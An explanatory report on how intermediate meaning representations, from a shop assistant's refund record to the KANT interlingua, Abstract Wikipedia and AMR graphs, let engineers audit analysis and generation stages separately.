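# Intermediate meaning representations and the separate auditing of stages in AI systems

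## What it means to divide a system at a representation of meaning

An intermediate meaning representation is an explicit statement of what an input means, which one part of an AI system produces and another part uses. Engineers have built such statements into systems such as translation programs, customer-service assistants and self-driving cars. They are useful because a person can check them separately from the output. If the output is wrong, the statement can help show whether the system made the error in interpreting the input or in responding to it.

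In the simplest form the system has two stages:

*z* = *f*(*x*),  *y* = *g*(*z*)

The analysis stage *f* turns the input *x* into the intermediate representation *z*. The generation stage *g* produces the output *y* (a text, a decision or an action) from *z*.

Suppose a customer writes to a British shop's automatic assistant on 14 March, "I bought a kettle on 2/3, order 4471, and I'd like my money back." The analysis stage turns the message into a record with three fields: request (refund), order number (4471) and days since purchase (12). The generation stage receives the record, applies the shop's rule that customers may return goods within 30 days, and writes a reply accepting the return. Real assistants have often had more parts. *TicketTalk* (2020), a paper on dialogue systems for transactions, describes a traditional division into understanding, state tracking (keeping a record of the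 conversation so far), choosing the next move and writing the reply. The paper argues for a single model instead, but acknowledges that the divided design is more transparent and in some respects easier to debug.

The shop's record consists of discrete symbols, which are items from a fixed list, such as words, labels or logical predicates. Neural networks compute with continuous numbers. A network represents a word, a sentence or an object as a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. The numbers that a layer of the network computes for a given input are called activations. Activations also pass from one part of a system to the next, so they can serve as *z* in the formula, but nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them.

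Much of modern machine learning does without a readable *z*. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together for the final output, with no separate target for what passes between them. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, uses speech recognition to explain the appeal. An older system would first pick out phonemes, the basic units of sound that linguists describe, and then assemble them into a transcript. Phonemes describe speech imperfectly, which limits any system that has to use them but not a large network trained on enough pairs of recordings and transcripts. With little data, the older design works better because the hand-built step supplies knowledge that the network would otherwise have to learn. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists similar problems with chains of modules in cars: errors compound, information is lost, and the modules' separate objectives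 may not match the overall one.

### Three conditions for auditing the stages separately

A stage audit checks one stage against a stated standard, using only that stage's input and output. Dividing a system in two makes such an audit possible only if three conditions hold. These conditions are this report's own analysis, though each is related to ideas in published work.

First, *z* must have a fixed meaning that an outsider can judge true or false of *x*. A clerk who knows nothing about the software can compare "days since purchase: 12" with the customer's message. Many things that researchers call representations would not meet this requirement. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects that machine learning researchers use the word for almost any causal step between input and output, and proposes a stricter sense. An internal state represents a feature if it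 carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A street map used only to soak up spilled milk would not qualify, because nobody is using the information it carries.

Even if a system uses a representation, an auditor may not be able to read it. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, separate the system's own mechanisms from any reading that the auditor supplies. A supplied reading is part of the measuring instrument, so the results depend on it. This is hardly a problem for the shop's record, because the generation stage receives the labels as part of its input. To read a vector, though, the auditor has to supply a decoder, and an apparent error in the vector may be an error in the decoder. Labels can also mislead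 when there is leakage, meaning that the representation contains information its labels do not state.

Second, *z* must be the sole channel: the output depends on the input only through the intermediate representation. In symbols,

*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = *P*(*y* | *z*)

Someone who knows the record cannot predict the reply any better by also seeing the message. The formula uses probabilities because a generation stage may vary its wording at random. A bypass is any route by which information reaches the output without appearing in *z*. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, describe a language for planning multi-step work by language models. It prevents bypasses by giving each step only the inputs that the plan explicitly passes to it, so a step that receives a summary cannot look back at the original document. They acknowledge that this structure has drawbacks and advise against it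 for quick prototypes and simple question answering.

The equation is weaker than it looks, because it would hold trivially if *z* were a complete copy of *x*, even if the generation stage could also read the message directly. Vectors can come close to being such a copy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language network computes for words in context hold as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. So even when the message can affect the output only through a vector, that vector may not contain any specific claim that an auditor could judge false.

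Third, there must be one standard for the right *z* given *x* and another for the right *y* given *z*. The shop has both, since a clerk can fill in the record by hand and the returns policy determines which replies are acceptable. Software testers call the lack of a known right answer the test-oracle problem. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, note that it is especially troublesome for intermediate components. Their partial remedy is the metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should compare when the tester changes the input in a known way. A politer wording of the kettle message should leave the record unchanged, and a different order number should change one field. A stage that always reads the first number in a date as the month can satisfy such rules and still be wrong. For this reason, Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that the first component to violate a rule may not be where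 the error began.

A declared standard can still be wrong. Quigley and Maynard note that agreement with it may show only conformity to an analyst's assignment of meanings. Declaring the standard at least lets other people see it and propose an alternative.

### Tracing a wrong reply

Suppose the assistant refuses to refund a kettle because the return period has ended. Someone opens the record and finds 39 days since purchase, because the analysis stage read 2/3 as 3 February instead of 2 March. Refusal was the correct reply given 39 days, so the fault lies in the analysis stage. If the record had contained the correct figure of 12 days, the fault would have been in the generation stage.

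The diagnosis is firmer after an intervention, which means changing the intermediate representation by hand to see whether the output changes as the representation's stated meaning implies. Ng gives a general procedure for a chain of components. An engineer replaces the first component's output with a perfect one made by hand and runs the rest. If the final output is now right, the engineer attributes the error to the first component, and otherwise moves on to the next. Here the shop would change 39 to 12 and run the generation stage again.

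Ng's procedure assigns each mistake to one component, so it can miss errors that separate audits of the two stages would find. Suppose the generation stage also had the wrong return period, 10 days instead of 30. The corrected record would still lead to a refusal, and the procedure would blame only the generation stage, although the original record was also false. Errors can also cancel each other out. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, explain that repairing one component can make the whole system worse when later components have adapted to its mistakes. If the analysis stage regularly overcounted by 14 days, somebody at the shop might have raised the limit to 44 days to stop the complaints. Correcting the count would then cause the assistant to accept late returns.

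Suppose the shop also passes the customer's message to the generation stage, perhaps so that replies can match the customer's tone. The record correctly contains 12, but the assistant still refuses. The generation stage may have misapplied the returns rule, or it may have read the date in the message as 3 February and ignored the record. These faults need different repairs, and the record doesn't show which one occurred. Passing the message along can also hide an error. If the record contains 39 but the generation stage works out the date from the message, the customer gets the right reply, and nobody notices the false record until a later reply depends on it. Editing the record also becomes less informative, since an unchanged reply may mean only that the stage was using the message.

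*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes a chain of language models in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works from the question and the planner's answer, and a critic receives the question and both answers. The paper attributes an error to the earliest stage whose mistake remains uncorrected in the final output. This rule always identifies a responsible stage, but when the planner and executor are both wrong, it attributes the error to the planner, even if the executor would have made the same mistake from the question alone.

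In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) address this difficulty for groups of cooperating language models, where a trace of which step used which information does not show whether a step introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Borrowing from work on contracts between parts of a program, they check at each hand-over whether the receiving step preserved the meaning of what it received, avoided treating uncertain information as fact, and respected the task's requirements. If the record is the receiving step's only source of information, a false record and a reply that follows from it are enough to identify an inherited error, but if the step has other sources, someone has to judge how it used each one.

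A record can also be correct and still omit something important. Suppose the customer adds that the kettle gave her son an electric shock. The three fields are still true, but the shock isn't in any of them. The reply follows the returns policy, accepting the refund and asking her to post the kettle back, but it doesn't ask about her son or give a safety warning. Both stages still pass their audits. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes the same problem in self-driving cars, where later modules cannot retrieve information that the representation does not contain.

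Ng suggests detecting this kind of flaw by comparing how well a skilled person would do with only the generation stage's input and with the original input. If the stage does as well as the person on the restricted input, but the person does much better with the original, the hand-over is deficient. The shop could add a field for faults and injuries or send the whole message along. In a comparable driving case, Ng prefers the extra field, arguing that raw input would make the later component's task too complex. An auditor has a second reason to prefer it, because sending the whole message creates a bypass.

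### A log and a representation the output depends on

Many systems produce intermediate text that looks like *z* but has no effect on the output. An assistant might compose its reply directly from the message and separately write "days since purchase: 12" to a file. A clerk could confirm that the line is true, but this would reveal nothing about the reply, which would have been the same without the line. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for failure reports: unless a post-mortem identifies the change of state that produced the failure, its "root cause" is a summary of what happened rather than an attribution. Similarly, Guan and colleagues observe that a workflow graph can show the order of steps without showing what each step received.

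A tester can find out whether the system uses a record or only logs it by changing the record and observing the reply. The tester changes 12 to 45 in the record, leaves the message unchanged, and runs the generation stage again. If the stage uses the record, the reply should become a refusal. A garbled or ruder reply would not count, because the change has to fit what the field is supposed to mean. Yetman quotes the philosopher Cao on this requirement, that behaviour should change in "intelligible ways relating to the putative content". A system can pass this test and still have a bypass, because the generation stage may draw on both the record and the message. To check for a bypass, the tester keeps the record fixed and substitutes a message about a purchase in January. If there is no bypass, the replies should stay the same apart from random variation.

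### What a stage audit adds to testing from outside

An outside tester submits inputs and examines outputs, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They contrast it with white-box access, which opens the whole system, including its activations, and grey-box access, which opens some of it. They object to relying on black-box access partly because it prevents auditors from studying components separately. At the shop, an outside tester would discover that the assistant refuses some valid refunds. A patient tester might notice that the refusals cluster on dates with a day number below 13 and guess the cause. With the record, the shop can check that guess directly.

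A more mathematical argument for dividing a system concerns rare failures. A tester who doesn't look inside a system needs on the order of 1/ε examples to ensure that it fails with probability below ε, or about a million examples for a failure rate of one in a million. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) shows that when a system divides into semantically meaningful modules, testing the modules on *m* examples can bound the whole system's failure rate well below 1/*m*. The derivation has a separate term for failures that occur even though every module worked properly. The shock from the kettle would fall under that term, and checking more dates and order numbers would not reduce it.

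A divided system still needs outside testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Chowdhury and D'Souza add that tests of isolated components miss faults that arise when the components interact. But dividing a system helps little if people still judge only the final output. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes this problem in modular assistants, where evaluating the system as a whole makes it hard to determine which module is responsible for the result.

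The cases below begin with representations that people designed and end with ones that researchers must look for inside a trained network. The first case is the interlingua of machine translation, which is meant to be independent of any particular human language.

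## Machine translation through an interlingua

Translation suits a system split into stages because the source text and the target text should mean the same thing. An interlingual translator writes that meaning down as an interlingua and produces the target text from the interlingua alone.

In the late 1960s the French researcher Bernard Vauquois drew a diagram, the Vauquois triangle, comparing this design with its alternatives. The source text is at the bottom left, the target text at the bottom right and the interlingua at the top. Direct translation runs along the base. A program replaces words with dictionary equivalents and reorders them by rules for that pair of languages. Transfer goes partway up. A program parses the source sentence into a grammatical structure, converts that into a structure for the target language, and builds the target sentence from it. Interlingual translation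 goes to the top, which removes the step of converting between the two languages.

An interlingua is attractive because it reduces the number of modules needed to translate between many languages. Translating between *n* languages in every direction takes *n*(*n* − 1) direct translators, since English to French and French to English are separate jobs. An interlingual design takes *n* analysers and *n* generators. With three languages, both designs need six modules. With ten, direct translation needs 90 and the interlingual design needs 20. Adding an eleventh language would require 20 new direct translators or two new interlingual modules. Transfer needs the most modules because it has an analyser and a generator for each language, plus a conversion module for each direction between two languages. For ten languages that makes 110, although a conversion module performs less of the work than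 a complete direct translator.

The count treats all modules as equally hard to build, which they aren't. Japanese has separate words for an older and a younger brother, so an interlingua that serves both Japanese and English has to represent the difference, even though many English sentences don't indicate which is meant. The designer of an interlingua has to settle many such questions, and each new language can raise more.

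### Inside KANT

KANT (Knowledge-based, Accurate Natural-language Translation) brought the interlingual design into commercial use. Mitamura, Nyberg and Carbonell described their Carnegie Mellon University prototype in *An Efficient Interlingua Translation System for Multi-lingual Document Production* (1991). It translated electronics manuals from English into Japanese, French and German. The machinery maker Caterpillar later chose the technology for its own manuals. KANT could analyse each English sentence once for all the target languages, whereas each direct translator would have to analyse it separately. The interlingua did not reduce the number of modules, however, because Caterpillar was translating only from English. Five target languages would need five direct translators or six interlingual modules.

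A sentence passes through four programs. The parser uses an English grammar and dictionary to build a grammatical structure. The interpreter turns this structure into a frame, which is a named concept with labelled slots that other concepts fill. The mapper picks words and a grammatical structure in the target language, and the generator turns these into a sentence. The first two programs form the analysis stage, and the last two form the generation stage.

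KANT produced the following frame for the instruction "Periodically clean the ventilation slots with your vacuum cleaner". The notes on the right were added for explanation.

```
(*E-CLEAN                           ; the event is cleaning
  (MOOD IMP)                        ; it is an instruction
  (EVENT-FREQUENCY &PERIODICALLY)   ; how often to do it
  (THEME (*O-VENTILATION-SLOT       ; what to clean
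    (NUMBER PL)                     ; more than one of them
    (REFERENCE DEFINITE)))          ; "the" slots
  (INSTRUMENT (*O-VACUUM-CLEANER    ; what to clean them with
    (PERSON SECOND)                 ; it is the reader's
    (POSSESSIVE +))))               ; own
```

Anyone who has learned the notation can compare each line with the English sentence. They could notice a missing "periodically" without knowing Japanese.

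The sentence has another grammatical reading, in which the slots come with a vacuum cleaner. KANT rules this out with a domain model, a catalogue of the things and actions that appear in the manuals. The entry for cleaning allows only cleaning instruments, such as vacuum cleaners, as the instrument. The entry for ventilation slots has no place for a vacuum cleaner, so the parser discards that reading.

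In the generation stage, the mapper's rules depend on context. One rule translates the concept of removing as *déposer* when the object is a chassis, while other contexts call for *enlever* or *dévisser*. The French cleaning instruction tells the reader to dust the ventilation grille with a vacuum cleaner. It replaces the slots with a single grille and omits "your", although the frame contains both details. A French technical writer might well have made the same choices. A mechanical comparison with the frame would report two errors, so an audit of this stage needs a person who knows how French manuals are written.

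The generation stage appears to receive information about the source sentence only through the frames. Nyberg and Mitamura (1996), in *Controlled Language and Knowledge-Based Machine Translation*, describe its input as the set of frames for that sentence. The analysis and generation stages both also consult the domain model, but it is the same for every sentence and so contains no information about any particular one.

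The stages are harder to separate when a sentence has several frames. "Push the button on the lower left of the screen" may refer to a physical switch or to a button on a display, and KANT produces a frame for each. It then has to choose one without human help, using what Nyberg and Mitamura call weak heuristics. One possibility they list is to try the frames in turn until one yields the fullest output. With that heuristic, the generation stage helps determine how the input is interpreted, so a wrong choice can't be clearly attributed to either stage.

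### The 1994 stage audit

*Evaluation Metrics for Knowledge-Based Machine Translation* (Nyberg, Mitamura and Carbonell, 1994) defines two rates for each of KANT's two halves and illustrates them with a hypothetical test of 100 sentences.

| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis coverage | Source sentences for which the analysis stage produces a frame | 90 of 100 |
| Analysis correctness | Frames that represent the source sentence completely and correctly | 85 of 90 |
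| Generation coverage | Correct frames for which the generation stage produces a sentence | 82 of 85 |
| Generation correctness | Target sentences that express the correct frame completely and correctly | 80 of 82 |

Translation correctness is the product of the four:

0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80

Each rate is calculated on the sentences that survived the previous stage, so the product reduces to 80 out of 100. If all the counts come from one run, the multiplication does not assume that errors in different modules are independent. The paper notes that developers often test modules separately, in which case the product is only an estimate. For example, if the sentences that survive analysis are mostly easy, a generation rate measured on frames of every difficulty will make the product too low. The formula also excludes correct translations that came from false frames, which a simple tally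 of correct outputs would include.

Small losses accumulate quickly. Four rates of 95% give a translation correctness of only about 81%, which is close to what KANT achieved.

The developers tested KANT on English-to-French translation of heavy-equipment manuals. They maintained fixed sets of sentences to check grammar, vocabulary and different kinds of manual as the system changed. For each major evaluation, they also drew random texts that had never been used to test KANT. In April 1994, they drew 17 random texts containing 608 sentences, and KANT produced French for 546 of them. An evaluator judged 467 fully correct. Another 24 were complete and easy to understand but had a flaw in grammar or formatting tags, which brought the total to 491. Translation correctness was therefore 77 to 81% of the 608 sentences.

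Of the 117 sentences that failed even the looser standard, 62 had no French output and 55 had output that was incomplete or hard to understand. In a repair manual, the missing sentences are probably less of a problem, because an editor can see a gap more easily than a wrong instruction.

These figures are much lower than the 100% accuracy that Mitamura and colleagues had reported for the prototype on more than 200 sentences written in advance. The two results are not directly comparable, because the subject matter differed and the developers were still improving the Caterpillar version. But the random texts are better evidence of how the system would perform on a new manual.

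The score also depended heavily on the choice of standard. In a four-sentence excerpt from the scoring sheet, no sentence was fully correct and one was acceptable, for a score of 0 to 25%. Counting correct words instead gave 37 out of 44, or 84%. Partial credit of this kind raised the upper figure for the whole test from 81% to 85%.

The published results separate the stages less well than the definitions do. The paper reports generation correctness of 86 to 90%, which is 467 to 491 correct sentences divided by all 546 French sentences. The paper's definition includes only sentences generated from correct frames. Unless the evaluator had already excluded the others, the reported rate counts analysis errors as generation errors. The paper doesn't give the number of frames or of correct frames, so readers can't calculate the two analysis rates or correct the generation rate.

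### Assigning a fault to a module

Diagnosing individual sentences was the more useful part of the audit. The evaluator, who had to know both languages and the subject matter, could view the parse and the interlingua beside each translation. For each faulty sentence, the evaluator recorded one code for the module responsible (parser, interpreter, mapper or generator) and another for the type of fault, such as a missing word or an incorrect frame. A program could then sort the faults by module and send them to the people who maintained it.

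KANT translated "Cut the bolt to a length of 203.2 mm" as "Ouvrez le boulon à une longueur de 203,2 mm", which tells the mechanic to open the bolt. An outside tester couldn't tell whether KANT had misinterpreted "cut" or had interpreted it correctly and chosen the wrong French verb. The evaluator coded the error `:MAP :LEX`, meaning that the mapper had selected the wrong French word. Because the fault occurred after the interlingua, the repair was to the French rules and required no change to the English analysis or the rules for other languages.

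Another sentence concerned the "typical location" of some bolts "which must be used on the 826C Compactors". The French translation omitted both the requirement to use the bolts and the model number of the compactors. The evaluator recorded both an incorrect interlingua representation and the mapper's failure to express part of it. Ng's procedure would have reduced these two faults to one.

After tabulating the codes, Nyberg and colleagues attributed most of the missing translations to gaps in the dictionaries, and most of the inaccurate ones to parts of the domain model that were incomplete or not general enough. They attributed very few errors to the English and French grammars or to the software. This finding is useful because a developer who saw only the 77% figure might have spent months rewriting a grammar that was working well.

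It is also the developers' assessment of their own system. The paper doesn't give the number of faults for each module or check whether two evaluators would assign the same code to a sentence. A module code is only the first step in the diagnosis, because the parser, interpreter and mapper all use the domain model, and a single gap in it could show up as a fault in any of them.

### The cost of a checkable interlingua

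The audit found faults in the parts of KANT that depended most on knowledge that people had to write down. In *The KANT System*, Nyberg and Mitamura thought that a knowledge base for translation on any subject was probably some years away, so they confined KANT to narrow technical fields. Even the prototype for electronics manuals had about 14,000 general word senses, several hundred technical terms and more than 500 concept frames, and the developers expected the domain model to grow rapidly.

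The system also placed demands on Caterpillar's writers, who had to use a controlled language, a version of English with a restricted vocabulary and grammar. Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt (1996) describe it in *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents*. It contained several thousand words, most with a single permitted meaning, and tens of thousands of technical phrases with one meaning each. It had no pronouns, and it limited conjunctions and subordinate clauses. The rules were meant to help the analysis stage, and in Nyberg and Mitamura's experience nothing improved accuracy more than limiting the ambiguity of words.

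An interactive checker ran the translation system's analysis on each sentence as the author worked, so any sentence that passed was certain to parse later. If the checker found two readings, it prompted the author to choose. For example, the heading "Clean Filters" could mean filters that are clean or an instruction to clean filters. Asking the author is a dependable way to get a correct frame, because the author knows the intended meaning, but it leaves some of the analysis to a person. Hayes and colleagues, whose company developed the system with Carnegie Mellon, admit to a "significant productivity hit" for authors, though Caterpillar considered it acceptable.

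English readers benefited somewhat. Staff at two American Caterpillar dealers compared old documents with controlled versions and preferred the controlled ones, partly because sentences without pronouns made sense on their own when a mechanic was skimming. Two dealers are a small sample, but their preference at least suggests that the restrictions did not make the manuals worse.

Few other companies could justify the expense. Caterpillar produced more than 100,000 new pages a year and wanted translations into as many as 35 languages. Its 150 or so writers worked in one building with the same software. At most of the other firms Hayes and colleagues considered, the department that wrote the manuals did not pay for translating them, so it would do the extra work and get none of the savings. For one of these firms, Diebold, Hayes and colleagues designed a looser controlled English and left the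 translation to people using software tools. They expected this to reduce translation costs by about 25%, which was less than the expected savings from the full system, but there was much less to build.

A more basic limit is that a company can impose controlled language only on text it writes itself, such as manuals, and not on newspaper articles or letters from foreign suppliers. Nyberg and Mitamura recognised that restricting grammar was less feasible for text from many outside sources.

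### Esperanto as an interlingua

Distributed Language Translation (DLT), a Dutch project of the 1980s, used a modified Esperanto as its interlingua. Esperanto already had a vocabulary for most subjects, so the designers did not have to invent a concept for every meaning. Its regular grammar made parsing easier, and using it made the interlingua easier to read for anyone who knew Esperanto.

In *Web-Scale Expressivity and Ambiguity in a Translation Interlingua*, Pool (2007) tested how precise this language was by translating a dozen sentences from health and human rights documents into it by hand. He chose highly ambiguous sentences. The language could express all of them and prevented most grammatical ambiguity, but not most ambiguity of meaning.

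One of the sentences was "Avoid prolonged exposure to excessive heat and humidity." English leaves open whether "excessive" also applies to the humidity. DLT's word endings and special marks on "and" force the writer to decide this, but not whether the reader should avoid heat and humidity separately or only in combination. Pool explains that the designers chose not to force distinctions that neither the source nor the target language was likely to make, because forcing them would only make automatic translation harder.

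That is sensible for a translator, because an ambiguity shared by both languages can pass through harmlessly, but it is a disadvantage for an auditor. If a sentence in the interlingua has two meanings, there may be no definite answer to whether it represents the source correctly, and the error may appear only when someone adds a target language that requires a choice. Pool's test was small and did not run DLT's software, so it shows what the language permitted but not how often the system made mistakes.

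### Why learned translation replaced it

Around 1990, researchers at IBM revived a statistical approach to translation. They trained a program on the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French, to estimate which French words and word orders were likely for a given English sentence. Similar statistical systems became dominant in the 2000s. In the mid-2010s, neural networks trained end-to-end on pairs of sentences displaced them. Google began moving its public translation service to a neural system in 2016.

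Learned systems avoided KANT's two main drawbacks. They learned from millions of sentence pairs that translators had already produced in their ordinary work, so nobody had to encode the meaning of each term or facts such as the possible uses of a vacuum cleaner. They also accepted any text. They might translate a newspaper article badly, but they still produced a translation, and engineers could improve them by adding more data.

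The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues more generally in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into AI systems, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computing power overtake these systems in the long run. On this view, an interlingua limits a system to the distinctions its designers thought of, as phonemes do in Ng's account of speech recognition.

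Defenders of the older design can reply that engineers lost the ability to audit stages separately when they moved to learned translators. Statistical systems still had parts that an engineer could inspect, such as tables of phrases and their likely translations, but these did not state what a sentence meant. A neural translator's intermediate representation consists of vectors. If the system mistranslates an instruction to cut a bolt as one to open it, nobody can look up a frame to see whether the error came before or after the interpretation of "cut". Researchers have since found features inside multilingual networks that several languages share, but finding them requires a separate investigation.

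The reply is correct about what was lost, but the 1994 audit helps to explain why so few people wanted to keep it. The audit traced most of KANT's faults to the dictionaries and the domain model, which experts had to do more work to fix. Knowing where a fault lay kept the developers from working on the wrong module, but it did little to reduce the work of supplying the missing knowledge. Learning from examples was a direct way to reduce that work.

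Competition between the designs also did not reward auditability. Nyberg and colleagues advise buyers to test translation systems from outside, and point out that only such tests are meaningful when the systems work in radically different ways. These tests don't measure how easily a system's errors can be traced. Traceability would matter more where a wrong sentence is dangerous, but a customer would still have to value it enough to pay for the interlingua. One later compromise kept a readable representation of meaning but trained the parser and generator on either side of it.

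### Abstract Wikipedia

The interlingual idea has returned in Abstract Wikipedia, a Wikimedia Foundation project to generate encyclopedia articles in many languages from language-independent content. The project responds to the imbalance between Wikipedia's language editions. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *A Path to a World Where Everyone Can Share in the Sum of All Knowledge*, more than 200 million people speak Swahili, but the Swahili Wikipedia is about a quarter of one percent the size of the English one and has 50 active editors.

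Abstract Wikipedia keeps the generation half of the old design but has no analysis stage to extract meaning from existing articles. Contributors build the abstract content themselves. According to the project's plan, programs called renderers turn this content into ordinary sentences, using facts and linguistic knowledge from Wikidata, Wikimedia's shared database. Volunteers write the renderers in Wikifunctions, a public library of functions that opened in 2023. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) describes the aim as writing an article once and making it available in many languages.

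This removes the hardest part of KANT and any errors a parser would introduce, but it requires even more of the authors. Caterpillar's staff had to write restricted English, while contributors to Abstract Wikipedia have to express an article in a form that the renderers can use. Michael Falk calls the project a "search for the perfect language" in his study of the underlying software, which e mln e and Bayer (2026) review in *WikiLambda the Ultimate*.

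Abstract Wikipedia is still at an early stage. A beta version opened in late March (Wikimedia Foundation, *Tech News 2026, week 14*, 2026) and had 200 content pages on 27 March (Wikimedia, 2026). The developers' task list on Wikimedia Phabricator calls for an "initial, local-only form", with the articles on the project's own site. In May the team was asking the Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian Wikipedias whether they would try the articles (Wikimedia Foundation, *Tech News 2026*, 2026). In July, updates on Wikifunctions' *Main Page* described integration on a test wiki and progress towards a first integration milestone.

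Some editors think this is too fast. In July, one noted in Wikifunctions' *Project chat* (2026) that the Foundation had approved the project in 2020 and expected the first articles in 2023. Others had said it was too early to evaluate the results, and the editor replied that it was then also too early to put them into Wikipedias.

Evaluators should at least be able to check the content and the renderers separately. Editors can compare the abstract content with its references, and speakers of each language can judge whether a renderer expresses it properly. Comparing languages also helps to locate faults. A wrong date in every edition probably comes from the shared content, whereas a mistake found only in Malayalam points to the Malayalam renderer or its dictionary data.

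## Meaning graphs between a learned parser and a learned generator

Systems built on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) keep a readable statement of meaning but place it between two neural networks, a parser and a generator. Laura Banarescu and colleagues published AMR's modern form in 2013. Each AMR is a graph that shows "who is doing what to whom" in a sentence, as *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) puts it. People write graphs for thousands of English sentences by hand. The parser learns from these examples to turn a sentence into a graph, and the generator learns to do the reverse.

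Like a learned translator, the parser accepts any English sentence, and its developers don't have to write a grammar or a domain model like KANT's. But its training examples are scarcer than a translator's because annotators have to draw the graphs specially. According to *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025), the AMR 3.0 collection contains 59,255 sentences with their graphs.

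### Reading a graph

The graph for "The boy wants to go" looks like this in AMR's text notation:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
            :ARG0 b))
```

The graph represents a wanting and a going. A boy does both, and the going is what he wants. The label `want-01` is the first sense of "want" in PropBank, a catalogue of English verb senses with numbered roles. For this sense, ARG0 is whoever wants something and ARG1 is what they want. The letters are variables that name the things in the graph. The variable *b* appears twice because the boy has two roles, although he is mentioned only once in the sentence.

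Sentences with different wording can share a graph. Ho reproduces an example in which "The man described the mission as a disaster" and "The man's description of the mission: disaster" are both represented as an act of describing, with a man, a mission and a disaster in its three roles. As with KANT's frames, a person can check such a graph against the sentence, and if the generator receives only the graph, the graph is its only source of information about the sentence.

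### Scoring a parser with Smatch

Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, introduced what became the standard score for a parser's graphs. It breaks each graph into triples, which are small statements that can match or fail to match. Leaving out the marker for its top node, the boy's graph has six:

```
instance(w, want-01)     ARG0(w, b)
instance(b, boy)         ARG1(w, g)
instance(g, go-01)       ARG0(g, b)
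```

Precision *P* is the share of the parser's triples that also appear in the human annotator's graph. Recall *R* is the share of the annotator's triples that the parser produced. Smatch combines them as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Two graphs may use different variable names for the same thing, so Smatch pairs up their variables in the way that gives the highest score. Trying every pairing would take too long for most sentences, so the software searches for a good one.

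Suppose a parser omits the last triple, which identifies who goes. Its precision is 5/5, its recall is 5/6 and its F1 is 0.91. The score drops by only nine points out of a hundred, even though the graph no longer shows whether the boy wants to leave or wants somebody else to leave. Omitting a negation lowers the score even less here. "The boy does not want to go" has a seventh triple that marks the wanting as negative, and a parser that omits only that triple has a precision of 6/6, a recall of 6/7 and an F1 of 0.92.

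Cai and Knight's example compares the boy's graph with the one for "the boy wants the football". Four triples match, out of five in one graph and six in the other, so a sentence with a different meaning still scores 0.73. Partial credit helps a developer tell whether this month's parser is better than last month's. For an auditor, it has the same weakness as counting correct words in KANT's translations, because a sentence can be wrong even when most of its pieces are right.

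### What current parser scores certify

The best parsers score about 0.85. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, ran six of them on the 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0 and got scores from 0.77 to 0.84. SPRING, a parser from 2021, scored highest. Ho lists a 2022 system at 0.854, so accuracy on this test seems to have changed little in several years.

General-purpose language models do badly without training for the task. Kumar and colleagues asked two of them, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-14B, to write graphs directly, and they scored 0.12 and 0.09. Neither is among the strongest models of 2026, so the result says little about those. It also says little about what such models could learn. Ho trained a much smaller one, LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on AMR examples and reports a score of 0.804. (Ho gives the size of the test set as 1,722 sentences,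 which is the size of the development set in the paper's own table, so the comparison with other parsers may not be exact.)

Ho's model had more trouble with complicated sentences. On a separate collection of graphs that other parsers had produced, 99% of its outputs were well-formed when the longest chain of relations in the graph had six links, but only 76% when it had twelve. A program can easily detect a malformed graph, but it can't tell from the form alone that a well-formed graph has the wrong person in a role.

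The human standard is uncertain too. Cai and Knight had four annotators draw graphs for 20 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and compared the graphs in pairs. Agreement scores for groups of four sentences ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 and averaged about 0.78. This was a small, early study, and the annotators came closer to their agreed graphs as it went on. Still, a parser that scores 0.84 is not necessarily wrong about the other 16%, because a second annotator might have agreed with it. A second annotator might also have rejected some of the triples that count as correct.

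An auditor also can't tell from an average score which graphs to distrust. Kumar and colleagues had each parser produce several candidate graphs for a sentence and took disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They then discarded the most uncertain sentences and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved. On their scale, 1 means that the worst graphs were discarded first, and 0 means the method did no better than discarding sentences at random. SPRING had the highest average, 0.265. One parser scored below zero with ten candidates, so its apparent confidence was misleading. An auditor who needs to know whether a particular graph is right still has to read it.

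### What a correct graph leaves out

Even a perfect parser would lose some of the information in a sentence. *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022) lists what AMR removes from English: number, definiteness, tense, word class and word order. "The boy wants to go", "The boy wanted to go" and "Boys want to go" therefore all have the same graph.

Suppose a system translates "The boy wanted to go" through the graph and produces a sentence in the present tense. The parser's graph matches the annotator's exactly and scores 1.0. The generator expresses everything in the graph, but the graph doesn't specify a tense, so the generator has to supply one. Both stages pass their audits, yet the translation is wrong. The electric shock in the kettle example was also missing from the intermediate record, but there the shop left out an unusual event, whereas AMR omits the tense of every verb.

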